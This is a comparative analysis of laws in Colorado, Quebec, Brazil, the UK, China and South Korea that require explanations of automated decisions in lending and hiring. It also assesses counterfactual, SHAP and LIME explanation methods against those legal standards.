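The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published in August, would restore the requirement to state the principal reasons for a decision. Much of it resembles Regulation B, but it goes further on inferences and on models that nobody can explain.

| Basis of the decision | Regulation B and its commentary | Colorado's August draft |
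|---|---|---|
| Internal standards or policies | Not a sufficient reason | Not a sufficient reason |
| Length of employment | Naming the factor is enough | Naming the factor is enough |
| An automatic-denial factor | The lender must name it | The organisation must name it |
| An inference about the person | No special rule | The inference and the data behind it |
| A risk score | Failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason | The score and the data behind it |
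| A model whose reasons the organisation cannot identify | No exception from giving reasons | The organisation does not comply |

In one of the draft's examples, an employer rejects an applicant because a system inferred her socioeconomic status from her job history and where she lives. The employer must tell her about the inference and both kinds of data, and she could then object that her address is weak evidence of her ability to do the job. Listing only "employment history and location" would tell her less. But a neural network might make such an inference internally without producing it as a separate output, and the employer could then disclose it only if someone had studied the model.

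The rule on unexplained models would turn the position in the CFPB's withdrawn circular into state law and extend it to hiring, housing and other fields. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warns employers that not knowing how a tool works will not protect them. In practice, employers would have to stop using a tool if they could not identify the principal reasons for its decisions.

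Senate Bill 26-189 requires the companies that develop the tools to give organisations the information they reasonably need for their disclosures, although developers may protect trade secrets. Under the August draft, developers should also include, where appropriate, instructions for determining the primary factors behind an individual output. The EU's AI Act does not link what a provider supplies as directly to what the affected person must receive.

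The rule seems defensible, though a court might disagree. An employer could object that the Attorney General cannot restore by regulation a duty that the legislators dropped. The Act's list of possible rules includes types of data and the role of the system, but not reasons. The Attorney General can reply that the list is not exhaustive and that the Act also calls for "meaningful and understandable information" about the decision. An employer that offers human review must also know the principal factors, because the Act requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand them.

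### What is still open in Colorado

The Department published a revised draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October, when the rules were not yet final. The Act requires the Attorney General to adopt rules by 1 January 2027, so organisations may have very little time to prepare. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months to prepare after publication. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

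Crenshaw mainly objects to a presumption in the October draft. The Department would presume that a system's output about someone materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw points out that a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. But the organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. It seems fair to make the organisation produce the records, since it holds them and the applicant does not.

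The Chamber also wants the Department to exclude tools that apply fixed human rules, such as a cut-off, because they involve no discretion. This exclusion would probably cover the CV program with its two-year rule, and perhaps the lending formula if staff had set its weights by hand. The lack of discretion makes these tools easier to explain, but a candidate whose dates the program misread needs an explanation just as much.

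Crenshaw also objects to giving people their final scores on request, because outsiders could use the scores to work out how a model operates. This could happen with the lending formula, which has four unknown numbers (the starting figure and three weights). Four applicants with suitably different data could compare their scores and solve for all four numbers. A few scores would reveal far less about a large neural network.

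For a refused applicant, Colorado's law mostly adds to the federal notice. The Act lets a lender use its ECOA notice to comply with both laws if the notice also meets the state's requirements. Under the August draft, the lender could do this by adding an explanation of the applicant's rights and instructions for getting more information about the system and its data, as long as it sent the notice within 30 days. The applicant would still get the principal reasons for the refusal, but no counterfactual or account of the weights.

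But she could also use them to have an incorrect missed payment corrected and to ask for a human review of the refusal, which federal law does not give her. The reviewer must consider the available evidence and not simply default to the score. The lender owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so it might argue that reviewing refusals of very small loans would cost too much.

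The applicant could not sue under the Act if the lender ignored her, because only the Attorney General can enforce it. Until 2030, the Attorney General must normally give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. According to Crenshaw, the Department has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". A lender that sends one vague letter is therefore unlikely to face a penalty under the Act, but the applicant can still sue under ECOA if the letter omits the specific reasons that federal law requires.

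## The laws compared, with Quebec, Brazil, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea

Colorado's draft rules would require organisations to state the principal reasons for automated decisions in hiring and housing as well as lending. Quebec has required much the same of businesses since September 2023. Brazil, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea each have their own rule.

### Quebec

A 2021 reform added section 12.1 to Légis Québec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993). The section applies when a business makes a decision "based exclusively on an automated processing" of personal information. The business must tell the person that the decision was made this way no later than when it tells her the decision. If she asks, it must also tell her which personal information it used, "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that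 led to the decision", and that she can have the information corrected.

The section does not ban automated decisions, so a business needs no exception to make them. It also does not require a decision to have serious effects, so a person refused a small discount by a program has the same right to reasons as a person refused a loan.

The duty to give the principal factors resembles the one in American credit law, but a Quebec lender must also disclose the data behind them. Because the explanation must cover what actually "led to" this particular decision, a general description of the scoring would not be enough, and neither would a plausible but false reason. The word "parameters" is as awkward here as in California, and a court would probably read it to mean criteria and thresholds. For the lender in the earlier example, which refused an applicant with 520 points, these would include the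 pass mark of 560 and the 60 points it deducts for a missed payment.

The applicant can submit observations to an employee who is "in a position to review the decision", although the section does not expressly require that employee to review it. Few other laws have a rule like section 11, which requires the business to keep the information it used for at least a year after the decision. The business therefore cannot delete the inputs and then claim it has nothing left to explain.

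### Brazil

Article 20 of Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions that define their credit, consumer or professional profile. On request, the controller must give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures it used, subject to commercial and industrial secrecy. If it withholds the information on that ground, the national data protection authority may audit the processing for discrimination. The original 2018 text required a person to carry out the review, but a 2019 amendment deleted that wording. A lender can therefore argue that a review by a second program satisfies the law.

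"Criteria and procedures" describes a procedural explanation, but Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has required explanations more specific to the person. In 2014, before the LGPD existed, it held that companies may keep a credit scoring formula secret but must tell consumers, on request, which of their personal information was weighed and where it came from. In 2024, in a case about a driver whom a ride-hailing app had removed, it held that the platform must tell a driver the reason for the removal and that the driver can ask for a review under Article 20. An AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies would give people affected by high-risk systems an express right to an explanation.

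### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to refuse someone a loan automatically, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records or relies on one new legal basis for processing.

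In exchange, Article 22C requires safeguards for every solely automated decision with serious effects. The controller must give the person "information about decisions" it has taken about her, and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator, which describes the change as a move from a prohibition to a "right of challenge with safeguards".

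ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), reads "information about decisions" broadly, though the phrase could mean very little. The controller must explain the actual outcome and cannot just repeat its privacy notice. It must give a concise rationale for the decision about this person, and it should name the factors that contributed and say whether another company's data influenced the result. The person does not have to ask for any of this. A refused borrower, for example, might need to know which data the lender processed, what period they covered and which risk factors the system identified.

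The GDPR phrase "logic involved" remains in the British rules on advance notice and access requests. For these, the ICO's draft *What rights do people have?* (2026) advises controllers against overly technical accounts of algorithms or code. Controllers need to know more than they disclose, so the draft recommends a system with an audit trail of the key decision points. If the system considered alternatives, the controller should also understand why the system did not prefer them.

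The guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The code is expected in 2027, and courts will have to take it into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026). The final guidance was due in the summer of 2026. The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November.

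Job candidates may not benefit much until employers recognise when their decisions are solely automated. Arnold & Porter report the regulator's finding that many employers using automated recruitment tools were probably making such decisions, and that several did not realise or admit it.

### China

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decision-making to be transparent and to produce fair results, and forbids unreasonable differences in price or other terms between customers. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can require the company to explain it and can refuse a decision made only by automated means.

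The article does not specify what the explanation must contain, so a lender could defend almost any of the four kinds. The emphasis on fair treatment gives some guidance. A customer who paid more than her neighbour for the same hotel room would need to know what made her price different, and she would learn little about that from a list of the data the website used about her.

The word "only" limits the right to refuse but does not appear in the right to an explanation. A loan applicant could therefore argue that she may ask for an explanation even if a loan officer reviewed her file. The lender could reply that the law's definition of automated decision-making requires a program to both assess the person and make the decision.

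China's regulators can examine a company's data practices more closely than its customers can. Audit rules in force since May 2025 require companies that handle the personal data of more than ten million people to audit their compliance at least every two years, and the authorities can order an audit where they see serious risks.

### South Korea

South Korea's Article 37-2, in force since March 2024, gives people an express right to an explanation. Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision* translates it as covering decisions made with a "completely automated system". People can refuse such a decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties, but generally not if the controller relies on consent, a contract or a law. They can ask for an explanation even if the effect is not significant or the controller relies on one of those grounds. For example, a borrower who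 agreed to automated scoring generally cannot refuse the result, but she can ask the lender to explain it.

The government's Enforcement Decree, in an English text from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), requires the explanation she gets to be concise and meaningful. It must cover the result, the main types of personal information used, the main criteria (including how those types of information affected the decision) and the procedure. The controller has 30 days to respond, which it can extend twice by up to 30 days if it has good grounds. She can also submit an opinion or further data, and the controller must tell her whether it took them into account.

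Every controller that makes such decisions must also publish its criteria and procedures, normally on its website. If a decision has no significant effect, the controller may answer a request with parts of that general information. The decree thus uses the public notice to explain the system and the individual answer to explain the decision, which avoids the years-long European argument over whether one phrase covered both.

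Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* points out that a similar provision in the Credit Information Act takes precedence for automated credit evaluation. Few people use the right to an explanation. Credit bureaus received 36,224 such requests between 2018 and mid-2022, compared with about 3.8 million enquiries by individuals about their scores. Those who asked for an explanation commonly wanted to know why their rating was low or had fallen, how to improve it, and why two bureaus disagreed.

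South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, adds that people affected by AI should be able to get a clear explanation of the main criteria and principles behind its final results, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Colorado's draft doesn't limit its explanation requirement to what is feasible.

### The laws side by side

In the table, S marks a statute or binding regulation, R a court ruling, and G guidance, official commentary or draft rules. Unmarked entries in the middle columns are inferences from the wording.

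| Law | Trigger | Who receives it, and when | System or decision | Kind of explanation | Adequate if | Trade secrets | Interpreted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated, serious effect (S) | Person, on request (S) | Both (R) | Procedural and specific to her; counterfactual accepted (R) | She can understand and contest the decision (R) | Authority or court weighs them case by case (R) | CJEU, national courts and authorities |
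| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Based on a high-risk system's output (S) | Person, on request (S) | Both (S) | Procedural, and principal reasons | "Clear and meaningful" (S) | No rule in Article 86 | No ruling identified |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessment involving automated processing (S) | Consumer, on request (S) | Both (S) | Procedural, with risks and effects | "Clear and comprehensible" (S) | No rule in Article 18(8) | No ruling identified |
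| Kenya: section 35 and regulation 22 | Solely automated, serious effect (S) | Person; notice automatic (S), factors on request (G) | Unclear (S), decision (G) | Procedural (S), principal factors (G) | "Meaningful" (S) | No specific rule | Regulator's guidance |
| Nigeria: section 37 | Solely automated, serious effect (S) | Person; notice in advance, data on request (S) | System (S), decision only by inference | Limited procedural account | No express standard | No specific rule | No ruling identified |
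| South Africa: POPIA, section 71 | Solely automated profiling, substantial effect (S) | Person, if the company relies on the contract exception (S) | Probably the decision | Principal reasons and part of the mechanism | She can make representations (S) | No rule in section 71 | No ruling identified |
| South Africa: National Credit Act | Credit refused or limited, by person or program (S) | Consumer, on request (S) | Decision (S) | One principal reason (S) | The reason is "dominant" (S) | No rule in section 62(1) | No ruling identified |
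| South Africa: PAJA, section 5 | Adverse action by a public body (S) | Person, on request (S) | Decision (S) | Reasons (S) | "Adequate" (S) | Body may depart from the duty if reasonable (S) | Courts, about human officials |
| US: ECOA and Regulation B | Credit refused, by person or program (S) | Applicant, at once or on request (S) | Decision (S) | Principal reasons (S) | Specific (S) and actually used (G) | Lender need not say how a factor counted (G) | CFPB commentary |
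| California | No human involvement, significant decision (S) | Consumer, on request; notice before use (S) | Both (S) | Procedural, with output and "parameters" (S) | "Meaningful" (S) | Business may withhold them (S) | No ruling; applies from 2027 |
| Colorado | Output materially influences the decision (S) | Person, within 30 days (S) | Both (S) | Procedural (S), principal reasons (G) | Plain language (S) | Developer may protect them (S) | Attorney General's draft rules |
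| Quebec: section 12.1 | Exclusively automated, any effect (S) | Person; notice automatic, details on request (S) | Decision (S) | Principal reasons, with the data (S) | The factors "led to the decision" (S) | No rule in section 12.1 | No ruling identified |
| Brazil: Article 20 | Solely automated, affects her interests (S) | Person, on request (S) | Unclear (S), decision for a removed driver (R) | Procedural (S) | "Clear and adequate" (S) | Controller may withhold; authority may audit (S) | Superior Court of Justice |
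| UK: Articles 15 and 22A to 22D | Solely automated, serious effect (S) | Person; decision automatic, logic on request (S) | Both (S) | Procedural and specific to her, with factors (G) | She can decide whether to challenge (G) | No rule in Article 22C | Regulator's draft guidance |
| China: Article 24 | Automated, major effect (S) | Person, on request (S) | Unclear | Unspecified | No express standard | No rule in Article 24 | No ruling identified |
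| South Korea: Article 37-2 | Completely automated system (S) | Person, on request; criteria published (S) | Both (S) | Procedural, with the main data and their influence (S) | "Concise and meaningful" (S) | Controller may refuse to protect others' interests (S) | Regulator's guidance |

Nine of the sixteen laws apply only to fully automated decisions, six also cover decisions in which a person took part, and China's could be read either way. This difference in scope partly predicts the kind of explanation a law requires. The American and South African credit laws and PAJA require reasons. They also apply to human decisions, and it makes more sense to ask a loan officer for reasons than for logic or parameters. Data protection laws written for decisions made by programs mostly require an explanation of logic, criteria or procedures.

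Quebec is the clearest exception to this pattern, because its privacy statute covers only automated decisions and still requires reasons. The Consumer Credit Directive is also an exception, because it requires an explanation of the "logic" even when an employee made the final decision.

### Procedure, reasons and counterfactuals

A fair hypothesis is that individuals mostly get procedural accounts and principal reasons, that lawmakers and courts accept counterfactuals but seldom require them, and that deeper technical access goes to authorities and courts. The lender's letter to the applicant it refused is a convenient way to test this. Each row below lists an addition to the letter.

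| What the letter tells her | Where she can insist on it |
|---|---|
| A program refused you | Kenya and Quebec by statute; the UK as part of information about the decision |
| We used your 20 months in the job, €1,200 a month and one missed payment | The EU under the CJEU's ruling; Quebec by statute |
| The missed payment counted most against you, then your time in the job | The US and Quebec by statute; Kenya under guidance |
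| Each missed payment takes 60 points off | Dutch and Austrian decisions that ordered disclosure of weights or influence |
| Without the missed payment you would have scored 580 | One German court's order against a credit bureau |
| This is how the model computed your score internally | Nowhere as a general right |

The first part of the hypothesis holds, with one correction. Courts and regulators that have looked closely at purely general accounts of the procedure have not been satisfied with them. The CJEU, the Austrian authority and the British draft guidance all call for more, and Kenya's regulator asks lenders for principal factors although the regulation mentions only logic. Under quite different statutes, the expected explanation is moving towards the same content, namely which facts about the person counted against her and roughly how much. Outside the EU, though, the evidence for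 this is still mostly guidance, which is easier to change than a ruling.

The second part overstates the legal support for counterfactuals. None of the sixteen laws mentions them. The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept them, and the Bayreuth court ordered a bureau to calculate scores with items of data left out, which comes close to requiring them. Elsewhere nobody with authority appears to have ruled on them, but that doesn't mean they are accepted. Suppose the letter contained only the sentence "With 40 months in your job, we would have approved you." In Quebec it would omit a principal factor, the missed payment, and in South Korea it would omit the procedure and most of the data. In the United States, it would omit the lender's first reason if the lender chose its reasons by comparing her with applicants near the pass mark. A lender can safely add a counterfactual to its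 letter in all these places, but sending only a counterfactual would be risky.

This is unfortunate for applicants, because the Korean requests suggest that many people want to know how to improve their rating, and a list of reasons tells them that only indirectly.

### Who gets to see more

The last part of the hypothesis is right about the powers of authorities and courts. European authorities and courts can examine a controller's trade secrets, and regulators in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa can demand information that an applicant could not get.

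In the EU, the authority or court can let the applicant see some of the secret information, so she may still get her explanation. Brazil's authority is allowed, but not required, to audit a company that withholds information, and the audit looks for discrimination. Suppose a Brazilian lender refused our applicant because of a missed payment that the bureau had recorded by mistake, and then claimed secrecy. An audit could find no discrimination in the formula, and she would still not know about the mistake.

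Individuals also get deeper access in exceptional cases. The Amsterdam court ordered Uber and Ola to disclose weights to drivers, and SCHUFA published its points table. Authorities' access is deeper mainly because they can demand formulas, documentation and test results. For a large neural network, even all of that may not show why the model refused someone.

### The same words in different courts

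The EU, the UK, Kenya and California all use the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", or nearly the same phrase, but only the EU has a leading judgment on it. A California court, unlike the CJEU, has no Czech or Polish version of the text to consult and no recital about an explanation of the decision reached. Some job candidates in California can also neither opt out nor appeal, so for them the explanation cannot serve a right to challenge the result. A court could reasonably conclude that "logic" requires less in California than in the EU, although the California rules partly compensate by expressly requiring businesses to disclose the output and how they used it.

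British courts may consider the CJEU's ruling but do not have to follow it, because it dates from after the UK left the EU's legal system. A British controller can also argue that "logic involved" in Article 15 need only describe the system, because Parliament has provided separately for information about individual decisions in Article 22C. Controllers in the EU do not have this argument. The draft guidance supports it slightly. Under the guidance, controllers "should" include past automated decisions in their answers to access requests, and the regulator uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). EU law requires controllers to explain the result on request. If the argument succeeded, a British applicant would lose little as long as Article 22C continued to be read generously. If a court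 read both provisions narrowly, she could receive only a general description of the scoring and a notice that she had failed.

Small differences in wording can also decide who gets an explanation. Suppose a Korean employer uses a program to interview 1,000 candidates and reject 900, and managers then interview the rest. Article 37-2 refers to a completely automated *system*, while the GDPR refers to a *decision* based solely on automated processing. A Korean court could hold that the hiring system includes the managers and so is not completely automated, in which case none of the 900 would have a right to an explanation. South Korea's regulator instead looks at each decision separately, and treats candidates rejected after the automated interview as covered. That reading is more sensible, since no manager considered those candidates, but it fits the statute less well, and a Korean court might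 not give the regulator's guidance much weight.

Courts may also differ on secrecy. The CJEU treated trade secrets as a reason to limit the right to an explanation in particular cases, whereas in Brazil the duty to inform is subject to secrecy from the outset. A Brazilian judge who agreed with the CJEU's ruling might still let a company withhold more than a European judge would.

The laws also face some pressure to converge. The EU allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose protection it considers equivalent to its own, including the UK and South Korea, so their regulators have a practical reason to stay fairly close to the GDPR. Courts also tend to borrow good arguments from courts elsewhere. The CJEU's argument from the right to contest should be easiest to use in South Africa and Quebec, where the statute already connects the information with a chance to respond. It will be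 harder to use in China, where Article 24 gives a right to refuse but no express right to contest.

In the UK, ministers may decide what the law requires before any judge does. Article 22D, introduced by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, lets the Secretary of State add safeguards by regulation, define meaningful human involvement, and declare that particular measures do not satisfy the duty to inform. The Secretary of State could use these powers to rule out form letters that list only the categories of data, or to declare that a light form of human review is enough to exempt a decision from the rules. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

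## Whether current explanation methods meet the legal standards

The lender in the earlier example can see from its scoring formula which facts counted against an applicant and roughly how much. A lender that uses a neural network, or a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees), has to work this out with a post hoc method, usually a counterfactual method or feature attribution. Either can give a clear and mathematically correct answer that still falls short of what the law requires.

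### Computing a counterfactual

A counterfactual method leaves the model as it is and searches for altered data that would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues, in their 2017 proposal for the GDPR, wrote the search as one formula:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x is the person's real data, x′ the altered data, f the model and y′ the result she wanted. The first term is a penalty for missing that result, and the second term is the distance between the real and the altered data. The program starts with a small λ, finds the x′ with the lowest total, and raises λ until the model's output is close enough to y′. It repeats this from several random starting points because a single search can get stuck at a poor answer.

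To put months, euros and missed payments on a common scale, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between one applicant and the median applicant. The distance is the sum of the results. A change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot between people. This distance also favours counterfactuals that alter only one or two features, which are easier to read.

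Suppose the deviation among the lender's applicants is 16 months for time in the job, 400 euros for income and one for missed payments. Our applicant needs 40 more points. Another 20 months in the job would be 1.25 units away, another 800 euros would be 2 units away, and removing the missed payment would be 1 unit away, so the method picks the missed payment. If the lender's applicants varied more, with a deviation of 25 months, the extra time in the job would be only 0.8 units away and the method would pick that instead. (If more than half of all applicants have no missed payments, the deviation for that feature is zero and the lender has to invent another unit.)

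Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures in their search for counterfactuals on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With a plain squared distance, the search produced fractional values for race. When the researchers allowed only the two real values, the search gave one student an earlier grade average of −1.6. With the weighted distance, it changed only that student's exam score. For two black students with below-average predictions, it also changed their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that a prediction is independent of race, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

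According to *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), the 2017 definition remains popular, but researchers now add constraints to it. A plausibility constraint keeps the altered data close to real people's data, which would rule out the negative grade average. An actionability constraint excludes changes to things a person can't change, such as race and age.

Limiting explanations to changes a person can make helps her plan but can make the decision harder to contest. Our applicant can't undo a missed payment, so a strictly actionable method would leave out the entry she is most likely to dispute. A lender that owes her an explanation she can use to contest the refusal, as in the EU or South Africa, should therefore also run the search without this constraint.

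### Dividing a score with Shapley values

Feature attribution starts from an average score and divides the gap between that and the applicant's score among her data. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the most widely used method, SHAP, which takes its rule for dividing the gap from game theory. The program reveals the applicant's data one factor at a time and records how each one changes the expected score. Because the order can matter, it averages over all possible orders:

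φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the full set of factors, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out factor i. The last bracket is the change in the expected score when the program reveals i after the factors in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

In a linear formula, a factor changes the score by the same amount whatever the program has already revealed. If the factors are treated as independent, the Shapley value is simply the factor's weight times its distance from the average. With the earlier reference applicant as the average, this gives:

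| Factor | Weight | Distance from average | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | 2 per month | 20 − 60 = −40 | −80 |
| Monthly income | 0.5 per ten euros | 120 − 160 = −40 | −20 |
| Missed payments | −60 each | 1 − 0 = 1 | −60 |

The values add up to −160, the gap between the average score of 680 and her 520. They match the 80, 20 and 60 points in the original refusal notice. For a formula like this one, SHAP and the American method of comparing an applicant with the average are the same calculation. SHAP extends that method to models that do not award separate points. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution that meets three reasonable conditions, including that the values sum to the model's output. Their proof does not establish which group's average the lender should use, and the order of the reasons depends on that choice.

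Shapley values are also harder to interpret when factors interact. Suppose the lender takes a further 60 points off anyone who has both a missed payment and less than 24 months in the job. Our applicant now scores 460 and is 100 points short. SHAP divides the extra 60 points equally, so it attributes 110 points to time in the job, 90 to the missed payment and 20 to income. Correcting the missed payment would also remove the extra deduction and raise her score by 120 points to 580, enough to get the loan. But she might conclude from the SHAP values that it would add only 90 points and leave her 10 short.

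An exact calculation needs the expected score for every combination of known factors. Three factors have eight combinations and thirty have more than a billion, so programs usually approximate. LIME, an older method, creates artificial variants of the applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results.

### Many true answers for one applicant

Even the lending formula allows many counterfactuals. Each extra month in the job reduces the extra income our applicant needs by 40 euros, so 21 combinations of whole months and extra income bring her to exactly 560, from 800 euros and no extra months to 20 months and no extra income. With complex models, the counterfactual also depends on the program that generates it. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods produce counterfactuals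 with significantly different values.

A lender can choose the true statement that gives the applicant least to dispute. This mainly undermines laws that connect the explanation with a right to respond, such as the GDPR and South Africa's POPIA. Wachter and colleagues suggested offering several counterfactuals, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods* supports combining several methods to produce a more varied set. But a letter with 21 options would not be concise. Giving one counterfactual for each factor that could have reversed the decision on its own seems a fair compromise, and our applicant would receive three.

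### Methods that disagree about the same model

Attribution methods can disagree about which factors mattered most. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks in 2022. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that they found median rank correlations below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

Newer results on credit data are similar. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features for a credit-risk model. The reported correlation of 0.43 means that they ordered eight of the 28 pairs of shared features in opposite ways. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. These rankings describe the model's overall behaviour, so they do not show how often individual applicants would get different reasons. On German credit data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*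 (2025) found that LIME shared only six top features with the versions of SHAP tested. *XALIGN* (2026) found that the methods sometimes disagree even about whether a value counts for or against a person.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* replies that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so they should not be expected to agree. Researchers should check that both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and are accurate enough approximations before treating a disagreement as a real conflict. This is a good defence of the methods, but it does not help a lender decide which reasons to give. South Africa's National Credit Act requires "the dominant reason" and Regulation B requires the principal reasons, but neither specifies a baseline for a neural network. If two defensible methods rank different factors first, the lender can choose between them without the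 applicant knowing there was a choice.

### Models that agree on the decision but not the reasons

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) applied the same explanation method to different models. It made 93,510 comparisons between models across 24 datasets, using only cases where both models made the same prediction. In 35.4 percent of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Explanations mostly agreed between models of the same type, but agreed much less between different types, such as a tree-based model and a linear one. In the paper's opening example, both kinds of model rate a defendant as high-risk, but the explanation for one is based mainly on prior convictions and the explanation for the other mainly on age.

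The models with "identical predictions" gave the same yes-or-no answers for the people in the data, but they could still assign different scores or give different answers for people outside the data. If two models gave the same score for every possible input, their SHAP values would also match, as long as both used the same baseline. The law requires the lender to explain why its own model refused the applicant, so a different explanation for another model does not make the lender's explanation false.

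The finding is a bigger problem for lenders that use a *surrogate*, a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. A lender might show that its surrogate makes the same decision as the real model for 99 percent of applicants, then take the reasons for its decisions from the surrogate. Thackshanaramana's results show that matching decisions do not guarantee matching reasons, so such a lender could breach both the EU requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" and the similar American rule.

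### Manipulation

LIME and common versions of SHAP test the model on artificial applicants, some of whom are unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. A dishonest lender could add a program that recognises these cases and sends them to a harmless formula, while a second formula that uses ethnic origin decides on the real applicants. The explanations would then describe the harmless formula. Slack and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in 2020. In 2021 they showed that a developer can also train a model so that its counterfactual explanations are unstable, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* recounts.

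A lender may also try to change an explanation by recoding the data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested this by grouping age into bands and found little effect on the overall ranking of features. The median correlation between the old and new rankings never fell below 0.979. But with three bands, age moved by at least one place for 80 percent of people under SHAP and 62 percent under LIME. If a lender gives only four reasons, a move from fourth to fifth would remove age from the letter. Running LIME twice on the same data changed the ranking more than recoding did, so a lender that disliked the first explanation could run LIME again.

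Manipulation undermines the requirement in European and American law that explanations be faithful, and makes explanations unreliable for uncovering discrimination. The applicant cannot detect it from her letter. An authority with access to the model could detect it by comparing the model's decisions on real files with the explanations. The European procedure for trade secrets and the Kenyan regulator's audit powers are therefore more useful against manipulation than a better explanation method.

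### Advice that expires when the model changes

Lenders retrain their models, and a counterfactual for the old model may fail on the new one. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that counterfactuals from one model often fail on another that performs about equally well. Suppose our applicant waits until she has been in her job for 40 months, as the lender advised, but the lender has meanwhile reduced the weight on time in the job from 2 points a month to 1.5. She now scores 540, and the lender refuses her again.

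The advice itself can cause the model to change. If many people follow it without becoming better at repaying, the next model will learn from their records that the factor they changed predicts repayment less well than it used to. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) defines a standard under which anyone whose changes would get them accepted by the original model must also be accepted by the updated one, however much of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice.

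None of the laws compared earlier expressly requires a lender to keep its advice valid. An expired counterfactual no longer works as guidance, but it is still a true account of the first refusal, so the applicant can still use it to contest that decision. A lender could at least give the advice an expiry date. If several model updates are equally accurate, it could also choose one that still approves applicants who followed its advice.

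### Scoring the methods against Article 86

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which explanation methods best fit the EU's AI Act. They started with 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept ten methods that at least ten of the surveys discussed. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether it includes only features that influenced the output and whether its answers are stable. They used ChatGPT to generate the first ratings, then changed every one after reviewing the literature. A legal expert on the team decided which properties each provision of the Act requires.

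The scoring for Article 86 requires an explanation to be faithful, stable and short, and gives half weight to resistance to manipulation. It does not require completeness, which fits the Act's reference to the "main elements" of a decision. The scores below run from 0 to 1. The scores for LIME and for DiCE, which generates several different counterfactuals, are derived from the published ratings and formula.

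| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules guided by SHAP values) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP still ranked first when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2. They did not vary the ratings this way, although the ratings matter more. DiCE received the lowest rating for stability because its counterfactuals change from one run to the next. If a lender made DiCE give consistent answers and its stability rating rose from 1 to 4, it would tie with SHAP at 0.80. SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness also assumes an exact calculation, which is rarely practical with many features.

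Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores do not prove compliance. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision, which none of the ten methods can provide. A SHAP chart, for example, does not show whether a loan officer could have overruled the system's score.

### What legal experts made of the explanations

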